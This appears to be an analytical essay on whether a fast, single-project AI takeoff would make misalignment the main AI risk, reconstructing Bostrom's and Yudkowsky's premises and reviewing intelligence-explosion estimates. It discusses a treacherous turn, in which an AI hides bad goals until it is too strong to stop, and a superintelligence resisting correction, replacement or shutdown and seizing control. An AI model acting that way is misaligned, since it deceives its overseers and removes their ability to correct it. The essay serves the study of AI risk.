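# Why a fast, concentrated AI takeoff is argued to make misalignment the main risk

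## The claim and the terms it uses

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. Some people have long argued that if this transition is very fast and happens within a single project, the main danger is misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. They reason that nobody would have time to use such a system for harm, society would have no time to decline under its influence, and the goals of the first superintelligence would determine everything that came afterwards.

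Whether the claim is right depends on which premises its conclusion needs. The usual versions of the argument combine claims about speed, concentration in one project, goal-directed agency, misalignment by default, the lack of a second attempt, and the exclusion of other risks. A reader can accept some of these and reject others. The terms are also ambiguous. Writers who agree that takeoff will be "fast" often mean different events, and "the main risk" can mean at least three things, one of which is compatible with the risk being small.

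The idea that AI might speed up its own development predates the argument about misalignment. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design even better machines. He concluded that there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Forethought, a research organisation, quotes this passage in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* and spells out the repetition that Good left implicit, in which one AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better at AI research than the one before.

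An intelligence explosion is a possible cause of a takeoff, but either could happen without the other. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who did most to develop the argument, at first explained a sudden takeoff by self-improvement and later suggested that it could happen without any. Good's loop also doesn't determine how long each round takes or how many projects are running it.

### Three ways to measure a takeoff

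AI Impacts, a research group, describes takeoff as AI going from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one, and says the criteria for when this has happened are generally ambiguous. Writers have used calendar time, economic growth, and how far the leading project is ahead of all others as criteria.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures takeoff in calendar time, from when a system is roughly human-level to when its intelligence is "vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal". According to Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020), Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts "minutes, hours, or days", moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. These categories don't cover takeoffs that last weeks, which fall between fast and moderate.

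During a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky predicted a fast, local jump in capability, which he called "FOOM". In *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), he defined "fast" as "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". Later that month, he wrote in *What I Think, If Not Why* that a FOOM taking two years would still support the argument, because computers run so much faster than neurons. A two-gigahertz processor core performs about 10^15 sequential operations in a week and about 10^17 in two years, a modest difference on that scale.

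A commenter replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but not unheard of. This is a concession, because a takeoff of a few hours leaves no time to respond even if everyone is watching, whereas the two-year scenario works only if the project stays hidden or those who see it fail to act.

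In this argument, a takeoff is fast if it is too short for institutions to respond, however many days it takes. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* reads Bostrom the same way, saying that a takeoff of days or hours is critical to his case because it leaves existing institutions effectively no time to check the system's growth. One contributor to the discussion of *slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* would measure the time from when senior government people grasp what is coming to when the first AI systems capable of a takeover appear. By that measure, a five-year takeoff is fast if governments notice it only in the last month.

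Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed an economic measure of takeoff speed in 2018. A takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over some full four-year period before the first single year in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, doubling takes more than two decades, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be an upheaval. An advantage of this test is that nobody has to decide when an AI counts as human-level. It also allows a third outcome, which Barnett calls "no takeoff", in which output never doubles within a year.

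The remaining measure is concentration. In a concentrated, or unipolar, takeoff, one project or system pulls far ahead of all others, while in a multipolar takeoff several stay comparable in power. The argument concerns a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world against all opposition, which is called a decisive strategic advantage. A holder who used it could establish what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single agency at the highest level of decision. In his exchange with Hanson, Yudkowsky pointed out that if a technology gives one party the option of becoming a singleton, it doesn't follow that the party will take that option or do any particular thing afterward.

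These measures can give conflicting results for the same history. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* gives the simplest mechanism, in which the AI-driven part of the economy starts from almost nothing and grows steadily alongside the rest. In the following illustration, the ordinary economy grows by 3% a year and the AI sector grows fivefold every year.

| Year | Ordinary economy | AI sector | Total output |
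|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 0.08 | 100.1 |
| 1 | 103.0 | 0.4 | 103.4 |
| 2 | 106.1 | 2 | 108.1 |
| 3 | 109.3 | 10 | 119.3 |
| 4 | 112.6 | 50 | 162.6 |
| 5 | 115.9 | 250 | 365.9 |

Output more than doubles in the fifth year, after rising by only 62% over the previous four, so this is a fast takeoff by Christiano's test. Yet the AI sector never grew suddenly, and anyone tracking it would have had years of warning. If the AI systems took the same five years to go from human level to strong superintelligence, Bostrom would call the takeoff moderate.

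A takeoff can also count as slow by Christiano's test and still include a sudden jump in capability. Suppose AI that is still below human level raises growth to 20% a year for four years. The economy doubles in that time, so the takeoff already counts as slow. One project then goes from human level to far beyond it in two weeks. Yudkowsky would call that fast, and he would be right to think that the earlier boom didn't make the jump take any longer, though it might have made governments more alert.

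Hanson treated fast growth and concentration separately. He thought AI could make the economy double within months, but he expected no project, or small set of projects, to outrun the rest of the world. People have nonetheless called his view "slow takeoff". *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a table on a personal wiki, lists a different combination from the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in which no project makes a sudden leap but one still gains a decisive strategic advantage, presumably by widening a small lead.

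The argument about misalignment depends on a takeoff that outpaces institutions and has a single winner. Rapid economic growth is neither necessary nor sufficient for such a takeoff, so forecasts of world output are only indirectly relevant. Clearer definitions will not end the dispute, however. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, concludes that differing definitions explain some of the disagreement among forecasters of human-level AI, but that much of it persists among people with similar training who look at the same data.

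### Misalignment, misuse and gradual erosion

An AI can be misaligned without being malicious. Yudkowsky's example is a developer who wants an AI to value human happiness and trains it on pictures of smiling people. The AI learns to value the smiles, and once it is powerful enough, it converts the galaxy into tiny molecular smiley faces. The danger to people comes from competition for materials and energy. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) argues that human survival uses up scarce resources, and that a superintelligence may have other uses for them. Plenty of misalignment is harmless, such as a chatbot that flatters its users against its developers' wishes. The argument concerns only systems able to act on a wrong goal at enormous scale.

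Misuse is when people deliberately use a working AI to do serious harm. *Total Tech Wars* (Hanson, 2008) quotes Carl Shulman, a researcher who took part in the 2008 debate, on a case close to the border between misuse and misalignment. He pointed out that if owners could keep "ems" (human minds copied into software) obedient enough for ordinary people to go on living off their capital, then someone could also use an obedient population of ems to impose a singleton on the world. An owner who wanted to rule everybody else could use an obedient AI in the same way. The outcome might be as permanent as anything a misaligned AI could bring about, but it would be misuse, because the AI would have exactly the goals its owner intended.

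Gradual erosion is the loss of human influence, bit by bit, through competition and dependence on AI, without a single decisive failure. Yudkowsky's summary of Hanson's forecast gives an example, although Yudkowsky warned that he might be misrepresenting it. In that summary, a large population of specialised AIs trade knowledge and skills, the whole economy improves itself together, and existing humans and companies make up an ever smaller fraction of it. Suppose humans run half of such an economy, and their half doubles every twenty years while the other half doubles every year. After ten years the human share is about 0.14%, without anyone having broken a law or seized anything. This erosion is gradual in the sense that it has no decisive moment, but it can be over within a decade, so whether a fast takeoff rules it out depends on how fast the takeoff is.

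Some ways for the future to go badly fall under none of these headings. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists decisions about the rights of digital beings and about who gets newly valuable resources in space, and warns that an intelligence explosion would force such decisions far faster than human institutions can handle. A society could get these decisions wrong even if its AI works as intended and nobody means harm. Comparing misalignment only with misuse and erosion therefore somewhat overstates misalignment's share of the total risk.

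### What "dominant" can mean

Someone who calls misalignment the main risk may mean that it accounts for most of the danger if takeoff is fast and concentrated. They may mean that it accounts for most of the danger from AI overall, with each kind of takeoff weighted by its likelihood. Or they may mean that the probability of a catastrophe from misalignment is high in absolute terms, however large the other risks are. People easily confuse these claims, and evidence for one can provide almost no support for another.

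Some invented figures illustrate the difference. Each entry is the chance of a catastrophe from the given cause, and each catastrophe has exactly one cause.

| | Slow takeoff, many projects | Fast takeoff, one project |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 12% | 9% |
| Misuse | 8% | 0.5% |
| Gradual erosion | 20% | 0.5% |
| Any of these | 40% | 10% |
| Misalignment as a share of the total | 30% | 90% |

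Misalignment's share of the risk rises from 30% in the slow world to 90% in the fast one, even though the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment falls from 12% to 9%. The conditional claim is therefore true in this example, but misalignment may not be the main AI risk overall. If the fast, concentrated takeoff has a one-in-five chance of happening, misalignment contributes 11.4 percentage points to a total risk of 34%, or about a third, and gradual erosion contributes more, at 16.1 points.

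Defenders of the argument would object to the top row, with some reason, because they would expect a fast takeoff to make misalignment likelier. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that a slow takeoff leaves time to test AIs slightly below human level and see how they behave. That may be true, but whether a fast takeoff makes misalignment likelier is a separate claim that needs its own support. If *m* is the risk from misalignment and *o* is all the other risks together, misalignment's share is *m*/(*m* + *o*). As *o* shrinks towards zero, the share approaches 100% for any positive *m*, even one in a thousand. Showing that a fast takeoff leaves no time for misuse or erosion is therefore enough to make misalignment dominant in the conditional sense, but not to establish how worried we should be.

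Yudkowsky meant more than the conditional claim. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he wrote, "The default case of FOOM is an unFriendly AI", with "unFriendly" meaning that the AI's goals are dangerously wrong. This is a claim about the level of risk, so it has to be supported by the premises that misalignment is the default and that nobody gets a second attempt. The 2010 paper by Yudkowsky and colleagues claims only that a broad range of AI designs could cause human extinction if an intelligence explosion carried them far enough, without saying how likely that is. Good evidence that developers can give an AI the goals they intend would lower that probability, but if every other risk had fallen to zero, misalignment would still make up all the remaining risk.

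## The argument written out as premises

Most of the argument comes from Yudkowsky's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Both explain how an AI with the wrong goals could end up in control of the world. To show that this is the main danger and not just a serious one, defenders need another premise, which they usually leave unstated.

### Yudkowsky's first-mover effect

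Yudkowsky defines a first-mover effect as a case where the future of intelligent life from Earth depends mainly on the makeup of the first mind to reach some key threshold of intelligence. One such threshold would be the point at which an AI's self-improvement sustains itself. For the effect to hold, the first AI past the threshold must be powerful enough to destroy humanity if its goals are wrong, and to protect people from later AIs if its goals are right.

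Bostrom's precedent is our own species. Chimpanzees are evolutionarily very close to us, but humans reached the key thresholds a little earlier and ended up with all the technology. He also mentions that humans took tens of thousands of years to spread across most of the globe, so a first mover can win everything without being fast in calendar time, as long as it stays far enough ahead that its rivals can't catch up or interfere.

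A first-mover effect changes what a safety plan has to achieve. Yudkowsky sorts plans by how many people have to cooperate. A local plan needs one capable group, a majoritarian plan needs most people, and a unanimous plan needs everyone. If a majority of safe AIs could contain a few dangerous ones, laws and shared research methods might be enough, given decades to put them in place. With a first-mover effect they would not be enough, because one careless project could be disastrous for everyone. Only one group has to get an AI's goals right, but it has to do so on the first try, before anyone else builds an AI to a lower standard. Yudkowsky calls this the difficult local scenario. It is still better than a world in which any single bad AI can cause a global catastrophe and no good AI can prevent it. He thought we would be doomed in that world, because someone would eventually build a bad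 AI.

Yudkowsky thought that sharp jumps in intelligence were the most probable course, but his strategy doesn't depend on that forecast alone. He argues that a plan designed for slow-growing AI fails catastrophically if there turns out to be a first mover, while people who plan for a first mover can switch to a majoritarian plan with little loss if no jump comes. He gives three reasons for assuming arbitrarily large jumps: they are likely, the assumption is conservative, and it discourages people from building AI they don't understand. The last two are good reasons for an engineer to over-design, but they aren't evidence that a jump will happen and don't belong in an estimate of the risk. Planning for a first mover also has a larger downside than he suggests, because it takes money, talent and political attention that might have done more good against misuse or gradual erosion if takeoff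 turns out to be slow.

The definition doesn't specify what kind of catastrophe a first mover would cause. If the first AI past the threshold obeys an owner who wants to rule the world, the outcome still depends on the AI's makeup, but the catastrophe is misuse. The first-mover effect therefore explains why the first AI would matter so much, but not why misalignment would be the main risk.

### Bostrom's route from a lead to catastrophe

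Bostrom splits the first-mover effect into several steps, starting with timing. If a takeoff is over within hours, days or weeks, the leading project will almost certainly finish before any other begins its own. If a takeoff lasts many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. Either outcome is possible for takeoffs of intermediate length, and he describes a one-year takeoff in which a six-month lead is decisive because growth accelerates near the end.

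The holder of a decisive strategic advantage still has to use it. Between 1945 and 1949 the United States was the only nuclear power, and Bostrom thinks it could in theory have created a singleton, either by threatening to destroy any rival nuclear programme or by bargaining for a strong world government with a nuclear monopoly. It proposed international control of nuclear technology in the Baruch plan of 1946, but Stalin rejected it and the United States did not attempt conquest.

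Bostrom lists several things that restrain people who could seize power. Extra resources are worth less and less to them, they follow rules that forbid some actions however much they would gain, they can't foresee how a takeover would turn out, and it may do appalling harm. They also risk betrayal by their allies. If sixty people out of a hundred seize power, thirty-five of the sixty can then push out the other twenty-five, and a smaller group can do the same to some of the thirty-five, so all hundred have a reason to keep the existing rules. A superintelligence might have none of these restraints. It might want unlimited resources and foresee the consequences of a takeover clearly, and if it is a single unified agent, it has no allies who could betray it.

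Bostrom's argument that the result would be catastrophic combines three claims. The first superintelligence might well gain a decisive strategic advantage. High intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis), so a superintelligence won't automatically be benevolent. And almost any final goal gives an AI reason to acquire resources and remove threats (the instrumental convergence thesis), which would endanger people because they compete for resources and might try to stop it. Bostrom says that a superintelligence that cares only about calculating the digits of pi is technically much easier to build than one that values human welfare, so without a special effort, the first superintelligence may have a goal of that sort.

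Bostrom hedges each premise. The first superintelligence "may" shape the future, "could easily" have goals unlike ours, and "would likely" have reason to seek resources without limit. He concludes that existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome", which is a weaker claim than calling it probable. If each of the three premises had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all three being true would be about 34%.

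Bostrom thinks a second chance is unlikely, because an unfriendly superintelligence would stop people from replacing it or changing its preferences. Testing the AI beforehand might not help, since an AI with bad goals could behave well until it was too strong to stop, which he calls a treacherous turn. He calls a failure malignant if it amounts to an existential catastrophe, and points out that such a failure can happen at most once.

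Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction, so a dictatorship that never ended could qualify. This matters because Bostrom says a singleton could also be a democracy or a tyranny, not only an AI with its own goals. He asks how many people's desires would control the design of the winning system. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, but they worked under a government accountable to an electorate of about a tenth of the world's adults. The number of people in control matters only if they can get the AI to do what they want, and then their own intentions become a danger. The three claims concern an AI that pursues something other than what those people want, and they include no estimate of which danger is greater.

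### The six premises

To get from these materials to the conclusion that misalignment is the main and irreversible way to fail, a defender needs six premises.

1. *Speed.* AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it too quickly for institutions to respond.
2. *Concentration.* One project or system gets so far ahead that it gains a decisive strategic advantage.
3. *Agency.* The leading system acts as a single agent and uses its advantage to pursue its goals.
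4. *Misalignment by default.* Unless the developers succeed at something very difficult, the system's goals differ from the ones they intended, and a superintelligence acting on those goals would be disastrous for people.
5. *One attempt.* If the first critical try fails, nobody can correct the failure. (The first critical try is the first time anyone runs an AI that could take over.)
6. *Exclusion of other risks.* Misuse, gradual erosion and other causes have little chance of producing a comparable catastrophe.

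Suppose all six premises are true. Then one system will be able to overrule everyone else (Concentration), and its goals will determine how it uses that power (Agency). Those goals will probably be wrong (Misalignment by default), especially since developers can't learn by failing at the real task (One attempt). The system will gain power too quickly for outsiders to step in (Speed), and no repairs will be possible afterwards (One attempt). A permanent catastrophe from misalignment is therefore likely. Since other catastrophes are unlikely (Exclusion), misalignment accounts for nearly all the danger.

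Concentration, Agency, Misalignment by default and One attempt together support the claim that the risk from misalignment is high. Exclusion supports a separate claim, that misalignment makes up a large share of the total risk even if the risk from it is small. Speed contributes mostly by making other premises easier to believe. A short takeoff could end the race before rivals start and leave no time for trial and error, for people to misuse AI, or for them to slowly become dependent on it.

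Writers usually argue openly for Speed, Concentration, Misalignment by default and One attempt. They often introduce Agency through their wording, since a reader who accepts the phrase "a superintelligent agent" has already granted much of the premise. Exclusion is the premise most often missing. Neither Yudkowsky's definition of the first-mover effect nor Bostrom's three claims include it, and without it their arguments could be sound even if some other risk from AI were larger.

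Exclusion is also a stronger premise than it looks, because it has to hold before, during and after the takeoff. Before the takeoff, people must not have caused a catastrophe with weaker AI. During it, the people running the leading project must be unable or unwilling to use their AI to seize the world. A short takeoff doesn't guarantee this, since an obedient AI could presumably take over as quickly as a disobedient one. If the takeoff lasts months or years, Bostrom himself expects groups to compete for advantage, and small groups to have special opportunities to gain disproportionate influence.

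Defenders have a better case for the period afterwards. Yudkowsky argued that solving the problem of AI should help considerably with the dangers of nanotechnology, but he could not see how nanotechnology would make it easier to build a safe AI. A superintelligence with good goals might similarly prevent later misuse and decline, though one that simply obeyed its owners would prevent only what they wanted it to prevent.

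Whether misalignment is also the main AI risk overall depends on how likely a fast, concentrated takeoff is. Let *p* be its probability, and let *m* and *o* be the chances of a catastrophe from misalignment and from all other causes if it happens. Let *m′* and *o′* be the corresponding chances if takeoff goes some other way, and assume again that each catastrophe has exactly one cause. Misalignment then makes up more than half of the total risk when

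*p*(*m* − *o*) > (1 − *p*)(*o′* − *m′*).

With the invented figures from the earlier table (*m* at 9%, *o* at 1%, *m′* at 12% and *o′* at 28%), the inequality holds only if *p* is above two-thirds. Someone who accepts the strongest forms of Misalignment by default and One attempt might instead put *m* at 90%, in which case *p* only has to exceed about 15%. The premises that make misalignment likely therefore strongly affect how probable such a takeoff has to be for the overall claim to hold.

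### How others have reconstructed the argument

Readers of Bostrom disagree about how much of his argument depends on speed. In *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, the philosopher Gregor Betz (2017) mapped how the argument's claims support one another. On his map, the case for an AI takeover has three main premises: orthogonality, instrumental convergence, and "Superpower", the claim that a seed superintelligence has the means to bring any resources on Earth under its control. The feedback loop in which AI improves AI supports only the claim that superintelligence is a serious possibility this century, and neither speed nor a first mover appears in any premise.

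Superpower already implies Concentration, so the omission is smaller than it looks. If three rival AIs each had the means that Superpower describes, they could get in each other's way, and none could count on controlling everything. Superpower therefore makes sense only for an AI without equals. Betz does leave out Bostrom's reason for expecting Concentration, which is the length of the takeoff compared with the gap between projects. Betz also equates existential catastrophe with the extinction of human civilisation. A permanent dictatorship may not count as a catastrophe under this narrower definition, which makes Exclusion easier to satisfy without any new evidence about misuse.

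*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018) has a separate premise for the decisive strategic advantage but, like Betz's map, none for speed. Its main objection is that Bostrom uses "intelligence" in three senses: the ability to do most of the mental tasks people can do, a single measurable quantity, and skill at prediction and planning. Runaway growth is plausible if intelligence is a single quantity. Skill at persuasion, hacking and scientific research follows only if the AI has the full human range of abilities. An AI that wants nothing but paperclips is believable only if it is good at planning and doesn't reflect on its goals as people do. If this is right, no single meaning of "intelligence" makes all of Bostrom's steps likely.

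Bostrom partly answers this by arguing that an AI good enough at improving intelligence could develop whatever other skills it lacked. A commenter on the essay adds that an AI could improve itself along several dimensions at once, and that many famous intellectuals have combined great learning with terrible aims. These replies make it harder to say that the steps can't all be true together, but they don't show that the missing skills would arrive quickly. Rapid progress in mathematics or programming is therefore good evidence for Speed only if the abilities an AI would need for a takeover are growing too.

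Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, gives suddenness a much larger role. He thinks Bostrom's *Superintelligence* relies on a discontinuity, a jump in AI capabilities instead of gradual progress. In his view, Bostrom needs this jump to argue that one AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, that developers can't solve alignment by trial and error, and that a treacherous turn is likely. A comment on Adamczewski's summary explains that an AI has to be much more capable than the next-best AI to dominate the world, and that if progress were gradual, people would presumably see weaker AIs try to hide their goals and fail.

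Betz and Adamczewski can both be right, because Betz's map shows what makes an AI takeover catastrophic once some AI is able to carry one out, while Adamczewski asks why anyone should expect an AI to get that far ahead without its developers noticing its goals.

Speed doesn't require a discontinuity, though. A takeoff could consist of a hundred small steps and still be over in a month. Concentration could still hold, because the leader might finish before its rivals began. Trial and error would be possible in principle but of little use if nobody had time to understand the errors. The treacherous turn depends more on a discontinuity, since with small steps some AI would probably be clumsy enough to give itself away, although the warning might come too late. Gradual progress doesn't guarantee that people will learn in time, either. Another commenter was confident only that a 200-year takeoff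 would be slow enough, and imagined decades of worsening accidents while countries disagreed bitterly about what to do. The dispute resumed in 2025 over a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Replying to *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Clara Collier said the book's argument still needs a "pretty radical discontinuity" between the first human-level AI and earlier systems.

Adamczewski also describes arguments for worrying about AI that don't need a jump. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace argue that misaligned AIs throughout the economy could cause human values to fade from prominence. This requires AIs to outclass people, but doesn't require any one AI to outclass the others. Adamczewski then lists misuse, war between great powers, and the erosion of values through competition, and judges that these are rarely existential in scale. That judgement would support Exclusion for reasons unrelated to time.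 If misuse and erosion can't produce an existential catastrophe, misalignment could be the main existential risk from AI even in a slow takeoff, and Speed would be irrelevant to the comparison. An obvious objection to this view is that a totalitarian regime could use AI to make itself permanent.

One reader of the summary objected that many people who worry about a sudden jump think it less than 50% likely but prepare for it anyway. This is a reasonable way to decide what to work on, and it is close to Yudkowsky's own reasoning about strategy. But a scenario can be worth preparing for even if most of the risk lies elsewhere, so the fact that these people prepare for a sudden jump is not evidence for the overall claim.

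### Removing one premise at a time

Denying one premise while keeping the other five shows how much the conclusion depends on it. Because the premises support one another, keeping a premise here means supposing it is true, whatever the grounds for it. For example, denying Speed removes the most common reason for believing Concentration, but Concentration could still be true for some other reason, as it was when humans outpaced the other apes. A kept premise can therefore remain logically possible while becoming much harder to believe.

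If Exclusion is false, the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment can stay as high as before, but the argument no longer gives a reason to think that the other dangers are small by comparison.

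## Whether capability can rise faster than anyone can respond

People who believe that a takeoff would outpace institutions (the Speed premise) usually argue that AI will take over the work of improving AI. That would speed up progress at first, but the effect might fade, because researchers find the easy improvements first and later ones take more work. Since 2025 several researchers have tried to estimate whether the speedup would outweigh this growing difficulty, and AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI already does.

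### When the feedback loop accelerates

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the loop for software, which includes everything that improves AI except better or more chips. AI systems at a company find more efficient training algorithms, create better training data, and find ways to run models more efficiently on the same chips. The company uses these improvements to train a better AI, which does research faster, and the cycle repeats.

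The cycles get shorter only if doubling total research effort more than doubles software efficiency. The number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort is called the return, *r*. When *r* is above 1, the AI's research speed grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement, and when *r* is below 1, the difficulty grows faster.

Suppose AI does all the research at a company with a fixed stock of chips, and doubling the software's efficiency doubles the research those chips do each day. A round ends when the company's total research effort has doubled since the round began, and the company switches to the improved software only then. The first round takes 100 days.

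| Round | Research needed | Speed if *r* = 1.2 | Days if *r* = 1.2 | Speed if *r* = 0.8 | Days if *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.3 | 87 | 1.7 | 115 |
| 3 | 4 | 5.3 | 76 | 3.0 | 132 |
| 4 | 8 | 12.1 | 66 | 5.3 | 152 |

The second round needs twice as much research as the first. With a return of 1.2, the AI works 2^1.2, or about 2.3, times as fast, so the round takes 87 days. With a return of 0.8, it works only 1.7 times as fast, and the round takes 115 days. With a return of *r*, each round lasts 2^(1 − *r*) times as long as the one before. Four rounds at a return of 1.2 take about 330 days and make software 28 times as efficient. At a return of 0.8, they take about 500 days and make it nine times as efficient. Progress therefore continues when the return is below 1, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

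A return above 1 doesn't make a takeoff fast, either. Eight rounds at a return of 1.2 multiply efficiency by about 780. They take around 520 days if the first round takes 100, and 155 days if it takes 30. The starting speed matters as much as the return here, and people arguing about whether there will be an intelligence explosion often leave it out.

The length of a takeoff also depends on how much ability each gain in efficiency adds. Forethought estimates that an efficiency gain of about 13 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) would be equivalent to four jumps in ability like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. At that rate, a 780-fold gain is slightly less than one such jump. Nobody knows how many jumps separate an AI that can do a researcher's job from one that could overpower everyone, so we couldn't calculate the length of a takeoff even if we knew *r* exactly.

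### Estimates of the return and the limits

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue from the history of AI research that the return could exceed 1, which would let feedback overcome diminishing returns. Forethought cites estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation, that each doubling of research input has produced between 0.8 and 3.5 doublings of efficiency in several areas of AI. After adjusting for other kinds of progress and for AI supplying only the thinking, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden put the return at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Forethought concludes that software progress is about as likely as not to accelerate on its own.

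In the example above, the second, third and fourth rounds would together take less than three weeks if the return were 3.6 and about two years if it were 0.4. A modest error in the central estimate could also change the answer, because lowering it by more than a sixth would put it below the threshold of 1.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, examines one reason a software explosion might be slower than past progress in algorithms suggests. Some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Companies have been making their training runs larger every year, so part of what looks like progress in algorithms comes from the extra chips. In a software explosion the stock of chips would hardly grow, so the same discoveries would help less.

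Davidson illustrates this with made-up numbers. A company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10^25 operations, and would have needed 10^26 to match it with its 2025 algorithms, so the new algorithms look 3.3 times as efficient. At the scale of its 2025 training run, they are only 2.5 times as efficient. If the company's research input grew 2.5-fold that year, the first figure gives a return of about 1.3 and the second a return of exactly 1. Davidson thinks the correction needed in practice is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months and their training runs don't grow much in between. He admits that he is guessing how they measure it, and asks them to publish the data needed to check.

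Training also takes time, about three months for a new leading model according to Forethought. This limits how often improvements arrive, but progress can still accelerate, because a company whose AI does ten times as much research in those three months can put ten times as much into the next model. A takeoff lasting days would have to come from a single training run, much faster training, or changes to an existing model. Such changes can take only days to make, and Epoch AI found that some improved a model as much as 5 to 30 times the computing power would. Forethought expects these gains to run out eventually, after which training time would again limit the pace.

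The loop must also reach a limit. To estimate this limit for software, Forethought starts from an AI that matches top human experts and takes 10^29 operations to train, about 100,000 times as many as a person uses in learning. Matching human learning efficiency would therefore make training five orders of magnitude more efficient, and Forethought guesses that another seven might be possible. AI could also help design chips, and robots could eventually build them, which would raise the limits but add delays.

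| What AI automates | Chance that progress accelerates | Longest delay in the loop | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 50% | months, to train a model | 12 orders of magnitude |
| Software and chip design | about 75% | many months, to print new chips | 18 orders of magnitude |
| Software, chip design and chip production | about 90% | years, to build factories | 23 orders of magnitude |

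These odds leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles. They also give Speed less support than they seem to. The explosion that Forethought considers nearly certain to accelerate depends on mines, robots and factories, which would be hard to hide and slow to build at first. Only the software version could plausibly start and finish before most governments had reacted, and its chance of accelerating is about that of a coin toss. (It would also concentrate power in the fewest hands.)

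Forethought says that effective computing power, which combines chips and software, has recently grown roughly tenfold a year. Using up all twelve orders of magnitude in software would therefore equal about twelve years of progress. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), concluded that a software explosion would probably compress more than three years of progress into less than one, but was unlikely to compress more than ten years. In the example with a return of 1.2, the first round would have to take about 70 days to fit three years of progress, a thousandfold gain, into one year.

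The estimate of the limits is the weakest part of this work. Davidson interviewed people about how far efficiency might go beyond the brain, and asked others to review their guesses. When readers objected, he agreed that the uncertainty was much larger than the model allowed for, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. Forethought's theoretical maximum is a hundred times the recent rate, with effective computing power doubling about once a day. At that rate a thousandfold gain would take ten days, but software might reach its limits before progress came close to that speed.

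### Why experiments could slow a superintelligence

The estimates so far concern how quickly AI could become superintelligent. A superintelligence would still need a way to overpower people, and finding one might take time. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, breaks a fast catastrophe into six conditions. Here "fast" means minutes to a couple of weeks, and "slow" means months to years.

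- T1: A superintelligent agent exists.
- T2: It already knows enough to cause a catastrophe (T2a), or it doesn't (T2b).
- T3: If it doesn't, it acquires the missing knowledge quickly (T3a) or slowly (T3b).
- T4: It turns its knowledge into control over something dangerous quickly (T4a) or slowly (T4b).
- T5: Its knowledge and control together make it able to cause a catastrophe.
- T6: It uses that ability to do harm quickly, eventually or never.

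A fast catastrophe follows if a superintelligent agent exists, has the knowledge it needs or gets it quickly, gains control quickly, and does harm quickly. Luuk mostly disputes that the agent could get the knowledge quickly. New technology depends on experiments, and intelligence doesn't speed up a chemical reaction or a clinical trial. A chemist needs days or weeks to make a new drug, toxicity tests take weeks or months, and trials in people take years. A superintelligence could choose better experiments, but it would still have to wait for the results.

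Luuk derives a limit on how much better choices can help. Suppose a share *q* of the available hypotheses are worth testing. An agent picks the best one with probability *b* and otherwise picks at random, so its chance of testing a useful hypothesis is *b* + (1 − *b*)*q*. The speed-up from intelligence is then

*M* = (*b*₁ + (1 − *b*₁)*q*) / (*b*₂ + (1 − *b*₂)*q*),

where *b*₁ belongs to the superintelligence and *b*₂ to an ordinary researcher. Luuk sets these at 0.9 and 0.1. If half of all hypotheses are useful, the superintelligence is only 1.7 times as fast, because the ordinary researcher often succeeds by luck. If one in a hundred is useful, it is 8.3 times as fast. However rare the useful hypotheses become, the speed-up never exceeds 0.9/0.1, or nine.

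The formula is correct, but the ceiling of nine depends on the value Luuk chose for the ordinary researcher. If that researcher picked the best hypothesis once in a thousand tries, the ceiling would be 900. The formula also assumes that both agents run one test at a time and that every test takes equally long. Thousands of copies of an AI could test many hypotheses at once, and a better scientist might design a quicker test. Luuk replies that parallel work has limited benefit when each discovery depends on earlier ones. This is a reasonable objection to very short timescales, but it doesn't establish any particular limit.

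Luuk also ran 3,000 simulations in which agents of different intelligence searched for useful hypotheses, some of which they could test only after confirming others. He assumed that a physical test took 100 times as long as a digital one. An agent that chose perfectly finished in 9.4 units of time in the digital setting and 902 in the physical one, about 95 times as long, which mostly reflects that assumption. The simulations show how slow tests would delay even a perfect researcher, but they aren't evidence about how slow real tests are.

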